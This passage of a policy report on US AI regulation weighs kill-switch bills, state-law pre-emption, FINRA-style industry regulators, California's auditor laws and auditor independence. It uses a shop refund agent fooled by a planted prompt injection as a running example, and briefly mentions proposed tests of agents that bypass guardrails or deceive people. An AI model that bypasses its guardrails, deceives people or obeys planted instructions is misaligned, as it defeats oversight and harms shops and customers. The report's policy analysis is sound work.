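Under the act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. If the act had been in force in June, Anthropic would have been entitled to reasons and a hearing for an order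 on those grounds, though the department might have argued that it had imposed its export controls on other grounds.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. It therefore might not cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

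Several proposals deal with agents specifically. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would maintain standards for using agents securely, with several layers of defence. It is the federal proposal closest to the refund agent's problems. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators from both parties worked on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators were divided over how far to go.

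Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### Attempts to override state law

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the other ways the administration has since tried to pre-empt those laws. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a single, light national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission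 invited comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules where they conflict.

None of these is a statute, and the three frontier laws still stand. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt them. But political pressure can still block state legislation without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah Republican's frontier AI bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

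As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, for example by requiring a spending cap on a shop's refund agent. In November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

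Industry wants one rulebook because complying with many is expensive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the trade group's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. On the group's own assumptions, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the figure is a poor measure of what complying with fifty sets of rules would cost. The worry about conflicting rules is reasonable in general, but weaker for frontier safety, where three states have copied one another closely.

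### The case for a mandate

A developer and its customers may both be unwilling to pay for a guardrail that mostly protects strangers. Liability can correct this if victims can prove their case and the developer can pay damages. A mandate doesn't depend on either condition, and it applies before anyone has been hurt.

A mandate can also reduce the sales a developer loses by delaying its product to add a guardrail. In the example of the guardrail that costs 10, liability raised the developer's share of the harm to 12. But the delay would have lost it another 3 in sales, bringing the total cost of the guardrail to 13, so the developer still left it out. If every competitor has to make the same delay, the developer keeps most of those sales, and the guardrail costs it less than its share of the harm. This works only among companies that the law covers and inspectors check.

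Legal standards also make those who decide how much risk the public bears accountable. Voters can remove a legislator who sets the limit too loosely, and a company can challenge an official who sets it unlawfully, but neither check applies to a chief executive's private judgement. This argument supports mandates with published rules, stated reasons and a right to be heard, all of which the Fable order lacked.

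### Objections and replies

**Rules go out of date.** Attackers can defeat a prescribed filter within months, but amending the statute that requires it may take years. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems before they applied. Legislators can write the goal into the statute and leave the details to an agency, as the FRONTIER Act does by giving officials 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Test results also go out of date, so the agency would have to keep improving the attacks it uses in testing. The speed of change is also an argument against freezing state law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" about a proposed three-year freeze.

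**Governments lack the experts.** This is the most serious practical objection, because a mandate that nobody can check properly may give buyers confidence they shouldn't have. Few people can attack an agent well, and developers pay them more than a ministry can. Developers also own the best automated attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. A regulator doesn't have to match these resources if it can demand a developer's records and hire outsiders, as the Commission now can. But it does need enough skilled staff to notice when a developer or an auditor has run an easy test.

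Small developers may not be able to afford a required audit. An audit costing $500,000 would take 10% of the revenue of a $5 million company, compared with 0.1% for a $500 million company. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* defends the bill's spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller companies. They do, but they also exempt the company that sells refund agents, however many shops it supplies. For such companies, it would make more sense to base the requirements on what the agent can do. Capping how much an agent can spend costs a small firm very little, and expensive attack tests could be reserved for agents that move large sums or read sensitive records.

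**Foreign and open-weight models are hard to regulate.** The open-weight models in Google DeepMind's tests had very little resistance to attack, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Strict rules at home might also push buyers towards weaker models from abroad. The EU partly addresses this by applying its Act to anyone who sells into the EU, wherever they are based. For agents, it is simpler to regulate the business that uses the model. A shop would then need the same cap on refunds whether its model came from California or Hangzhou. This would not stop a criminal from using an open model to attack the shop, but neither would guardrails on the shop's suppliers.

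Existing law is largely enough to deal with the refund agent's £40 losses. Fraud is already a crime, negligent companies already pay damages, and European data protection law already requires shops to keep customer records secure. The shop bears the losses itself and can set a cap, so a regulator would add little. Existing law is much less adequate for agents that harm strangers. Laws against hacking generally require intent, which is hard to prove against a company whose agent broke into somebody's system without being told to. Two of the pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims of such break-ins sue the agent's developer or operator, but only after the break-in had happened.

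## Industry standards bodies under government supervision

Governments struggle to hire people who are good at attacking agents, and the developers that employ such people have reasons to judge themselves leniently. Supervised self-regulation, in which an industry body makes and enforces rules under the oversight of a government agency, is meant to address both problems. Several 2026 proposals for AI are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokerage firms.

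### How FINRA governs brokers

Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, mostly through fees, and FINRA writes rules for them, inspects them and punishes them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. A typical rule works like this:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, usually after consulting member firms, and its board approves it.
2. FINRA files the rule with the SEC, which asks the public for comments and then approves or rejects it.
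3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms. Its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rule.
4. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

According to Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), the SEC can also delete or rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does. Thomas counts 12 public governors and 10 industry governors on FINRA's board. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a member firm.

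Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. A firm that resigns to escape FINRA's rules therefore loses its business. By contrast, a developer that withdrew from the White House Accord could keep selling its models.

Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas argues that they suit industries whose technology changes too fast for an agency to keep up. He estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. The industry could afford the $200 million a year that 200 such engineers would cost. Such a body could also replace its test attacker every few months without waiting for a new statute.

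### Four proposals from 2026

Google and the heads of three frontier developers published plans within five weeks of each other. Dario Amodei's essay came first, on 10 June, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises the accompanying framework. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Sam Altman described an international forum in a *Financial Times* piece quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, then proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

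| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The law sets the duties, and developers write their own safety frameworks | At least one independent evaluator for each developer | A government agency that can block a release, with fines tied to worldwide revenue |
| Google | The FARO, but each developer until the FARO has standards | Professional audit firms, once a year | The FARO, subject to a federal agency's veto |
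| Altman | A US-led forum of governments, technical experts and others | The forum, by means still to be settled | The forum, by limiting access to the technology to those who follow the rules |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model would have to pass before release in the US |

The standards body Hassabis proposes would start with voluntary reviews, up to 30 days before a model's release. Once its tests had proved effective, developers would have to pass them. He doesn't specify who would decide that they were effective, or by when. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI* that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory. Without one, even a developer that sincerely supports the plan might never have to pass one of the tests.

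Under Google's plan, auditors would first check only whether a developer had followed its own published framework, much as auditors in Illinois will from 2028. The developer could correct problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and details of unfixed weaknesses, but it leaves a shop with no more evidence for choosing a model. Walker (2026), Google's head of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary, so the plan is less binding than the comparison with FINRA suggests.

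Anthropic wants the strongest public regulator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before they fly. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants the agency to be able to block models from the first day. Anthropic's summary is more flexible, letting policymakers start with a lighter approach and tighten it later. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

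Politicians and executives have compared Altman's forum to bodies with very different powers. Altman cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official cited in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. That board coordinates financial regulators but can't compel them to act. Inspecting AI developers would be harder than inspecting reactors, because an outsider can't easily tell what a company is training inside a data centre.

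None of the four would do much to help the shop with the refund agent. Google wants existing law to deal with widely used applications, and Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier. Both focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tech Policy Press's *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* objects that a company that divides AI this way helps decide which harms get special attention.

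Hassabis proposes testing whether agents try to bypass their guardrails or deceive people. Those tests address overreach by the agent rather than attacks on it, such as a fraudster planting a courier's note. He also wants the standards body to update its tests about every quarter and eventually build its own in secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. Both ideas would work equally well for adaptive prompt injection tests, which the body could add without changing its structure.

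### Private regulators that compete

FINRA's members cannot choose a competing regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" in which several regulators would compete. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraud, and license private companies as regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

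Suppose each seller of refund agents must hire one of three licensed regulators. The first is strict and uses old methods. The second has built a better automated attacker, which finds the same flaws as the first regulator and identifies cheaper fixes. The third is lenient and overlooks most flaws.

| Regulator | Fee | Cost of required fixes | Total cost to the seller | Fraud that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
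| Strict, old methods | 2 | 8 | 10 | Low |
| Strict, better methods | 1 | 5 | 6 | Low |
| Lenient | 1 | 2 | 3 | High |

If nobody measures fraud, sellers choose the lenient regulator and pay 3. Suppose the government fines sellers 30 for too much fraud and catches one offender in five. The lenient regulator then costs a seller an average of 3 + 0.2 × 30 = 9, so the seller prefers the second regulator, which costs 6. Without the second regulator, the seller would still choose the lenient one, because the alternative costs 10. Better methods therefore make modest enforcement more effective, but competition produces leniency when there is no enforcement.

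Regulatory markets have a good chance of working for refunds, because shops can count their losses each year. They are less likely to work for rare disasters, since a regulator whose clients cause no catastrophe for three years may be excellent or merely lucky. The government would have to judge it by the quality of its tests instead. The federally licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act would pose this difficulty because they would judge catastrophic risk.

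### California's voluntary auditors

California came close to creating such a market and then passed something weaker. Under the 2025 version of a bill called SB 813, private bodies would have certified developers that took enough care, and withdrawn certificates from unsafe models. Certification would have protected developers from some legal claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The attorney general would have had much less power over the private bodies than the SEC has over FINRA. The attorney general would have chosen them but couldn't have modified their plans, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*, an analysis of that version.

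A protection like that rewards lenient certification. A developer that expects lawsuits benefits from a certificate even if the certifier barely checked its product, and victims lose a legal claim.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) list both as enacted. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, which must show that they know how to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, as quoted in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A court can therefore weigh an audit according to how thorough it was.

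AB 1405 sets mandatory rules for AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell a covered AI audit in California without registering. Auditors may not take part in an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client within the past 12 months. Their reports must describe the audit's scope and limits, the results, and whether the client followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years.

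These rules would forbid a firm from reviewing controls it had helped design, as in the case Desai described. But the law covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not cover an audit that a developer commissions solely to satisfy the White House Accord.

Neither law sets a level of attack that an agent must withstand, so the quality of the audits will depend on the agency's criteria for designating organisations. An executive order of 18 September requires the agency to publish these criteria by 1 May 2027. The order also asked the agency for recommendations by 16 November on bolder measures, including placing verifiers inside frontier developers' offices.

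### FINRA's record

Critics have long accused FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn reports that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. An industry-funded body has little reason to raise its fines enough to change that.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which would warn investors away, but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it used public records that others can check.

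This evidence shows particular failures, but it doesn't show that a government agency would have done better. Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme for years through a brokerage that FINRA's examiners inspected, and the SEC's staff also missed it despite repeated tips. A fair comparison would need similar firms under each kind of regulator, but FINRA membership is compulsory for US brokerages.

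FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, so losing the goodwill of one does it little harm. A frontier AI body might have fewer than ten members, each of which could threaten its budget or slow its access to models. However, a handful of companies is much easier to inspect closely, and a body with only a few tests to run could run them well.

FINRA also rarely has to invent its basic inspection methods. An examiner can compare a client's instructions with the trades that followed, whereas someone testing an AI agent has to look for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

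### Boeing and delegated inspection

The FAA has the legal power that Amodei wants for AI, yet it leaves much of the inspection to the manufacturer. Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, carry out many approvals on the FAA's behalf. This makes sense in ordinary cases, since they know the aircraft well and the FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how government supervision of industry can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail. An early safety assessment was based on a limit of 0.6 degrees of movement at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft didn't learn of the change. The software could also act on a faulty reading from a single sensor. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, regulators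 grounded the aircraft worldwide. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS.

The power to block an unsafe product was therefore no use to officials whose information about it was outdated. The same could happen with an agent. Suppose an evaluator approves a refund agent with a £50 limit, and a month later the shop raises the limit to £2,500 and lets the agent issue vouchers. The model hasn't changed, but the evaluator approved a much less dangerous system than the one now in use. So a standard should require a new assessment whenever a company gives its agent more access.

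An AI standards body would be safer than Boeing's arrangement in one respect, because it would employ the examiners itself. But Thomas also proposes that developers designate safety officers, licensed by the body, to sign off on evaluations. The developers would still decide these officers' pay and promotion. A licence that officers could take to another employer would make it easier for them to refuse a bad approval, but it wouldn't remove the pressure.

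After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act for it and restricted interference from their managers. Those reforms would transfer easily to AI, but the engineering knowledge that makes aircraft inspection reliable does not yet exist for agents. Engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but they have no comparable way to calculate how an agent will respond to a cleverly worded attack.

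### Card security by contract

Any shop that takes card payments has to follow security standards that no government wrote. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies set up a council in 2006 to maintain rules on protecting card data. The card companies' contracts require banks to follow the rules, and the banks in turn require shops to follow them. The largest shops usually need an outside assessor, while small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Banks can charge fees to shops that break the rules, and those shops may eventually lose the ability to take cards.

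Contracts make these rules compulsory in practice for most shops, without a statute or a regulator. But certified companies haven't reliably been secure. The payment processor Heartland passed an assessment in 2008, the same year criminals stole data on as many as 130 million cards from it. A Visa executive claimed in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If investigators conclude after every theft that the victim must have broken a rule somewhere, no theft can count as evidence against the standard, and customers learn very little from the certificate.

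Card companies have some reason to care about fraud because people stop using cards they don't trust. They have also moved losses to whoever could prevent them. In October 2015, for example, US networks began making either the bank or the shop pay for some counterfeit-card fraud, depending on which hadn't adopted chip technology. A frontier developer doesn't normally pay for a shop's mistaken refunds, so it would have less reason to write strict rules about them.

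This precedent fits the refund agent better than FINRA does. A card network could refuse an agent's refunds unless the shop's payment software enforced a cap, and it could test that cap without examining the model. But the rule wouldn't protect a third party whose records the agent leaked, and small shops would have no vote on the terms.

### Capture and unequal burdens

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the interests of the firms they govern. An AI standards body would be vulnerable because developers know far more about their models than anyone else and would provide most of its funding. Developers might write a test that allows an attacker only ten attempts and present this limit as a technical necessity.

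Thomas proposes several defences. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new one would need majority support from both groups. The supervisor could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body's version was inadequate. He also expects developers to want strict checks on their rivals. This rivalry helps when one company finds a rule easier to meet than the others do, but not when every company prefers a weak test. In that case, a supervisor with its own skilled staff is the better protection.

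Even a majority of public governors may not stay independent. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that the governors' interests can shift, so that the board gradually loses sight of public priorities. They would use AI companies' money only for shared testing equipment, not for writing the standards.

Capture can also mean rules that are too strict for newcomers. Axios notes that the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. Thomas's proposal answers much of this objection because it would include only companies with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, and anyone who can pay for that much computing can afford an audit.

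The threshold doesn't help with open-weight models, because their developers may be abroad and have no reason to cooperate. Thomas would instead make the businesses that deploy these models responsible. The government would keep a register of models that had passed its tests, paying for some of the tests itself, and a business would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. A shop that adapts an open model to its own refund policy might not know whether it had weakened them. It would be fairer to exempt agents with tight permissions, because those permissions don't depend on the model's training.

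### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Nguyen and colleagues compare such auditors to credit rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405 removes some conflicts of interest, but the developer can still choose and pay its auditor.

Thomas proposes a common fund, paid for by charging companies that sell computing power. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the standards body's income. The body could then assign auditors instead of letting developers pick them. This would cost no more than the present arrangement and would do more for independence than another rule about conflicts of interest.

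An auditor also needs guaranteed access to models. Nguyen and colleagues recommend putting funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, so that a developer can't quietly withdraw either after a bad report. They would also certify a company's processes and monitoring rather than a single set of test results, which soon goes out of date. That isn't enough for an agent, because good procedures don't make it robust and buyers also need recent attack results.

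### When competitors cooperate

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. Two developers that shared a list of new prompt injections would probably face little risk. But if they agreed to delay their next models by three months, a customer could argue that they had restricted supply to keep prices up, even if their motive was safety. This objection is particularly relevant to Hassabis's proposed standards body, which could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

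Thomas recommends that Congress create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. Until then, he thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. An exception should cover a narrow list of activities, such as sharing attacks and postponing a release after a failed test, and require a public official to approve any agreed delay. Without these limits, companies could use the standards body to discuss prices or keep out a rival.

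### Public accountability

Voters can't remove FINRA's board, and they couldn't remove an AI body's board either. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Google's confidential reports would further weaken accountability because the public couldn't judge the developers or the body supervising them.

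Thomas sees distance from politicians as an advantage. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas would rely on a private board that the president can't dismiss. His design limits the board's independence, because the supervising agency could veto its members and would approve its budget. The agency probably has to keep a good deal of control for constitutional reasons, since courts don't allow a private body's rules to bind anyone until the government has approved them. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by Kevin Frazier on whether such a body for AI could meet these requirements. Frazier also argues that existing government systems aren't suited to detecting the risks of advanced models.

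Others would give the final decision to the government. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a federal licence for each frontier model. A neutral agency would set the standards, approved private auditors would check the model, and the government would issue the licence. The audit would count as approved after a set time unless officials objected, so an overworked agency couldn't delay a release forever. However, a dangerous model could be released because the agency didn't review the audit in time.

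Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, prefer a new expert agency that would also enforce rules on competition and data. Thomas objects to such proposals because Congress has never given an agency high salaries and fast procedures, though in theory it could. That is a good reason to expect a private body to start sooner, but it doesn't justify keeping the body's test methods, results or votes secret. A statute could require the body to publish all of these, with only dangerous details removed.

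### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no AI equivalent of FINRA. Hassabis hoped to have one running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. In July the Trump administration was considering such an independent regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Thomas describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, under which the SEC would supervise the regulator. In September the administration announced the voluntary Accord instead. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed a self-regulatory body among the ideas under discussion.

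No existing statute gives such a body power over AI developers. The SEC's authority over FINRA is limited to securities, and the law behind the electricity grid's reliability body applies only to the grid. Without a new law, developers could still set up an organisation and agree to follow its rules, but they would be free to leave it.

California is further ahead. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to its author's announcement on the California Senate website, but the state has until May to publish the criteria for designating verification organisations. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the separate register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Designated organisations will be able to audit developers that ask them to, but they will have no power to block a model or fine anyone.
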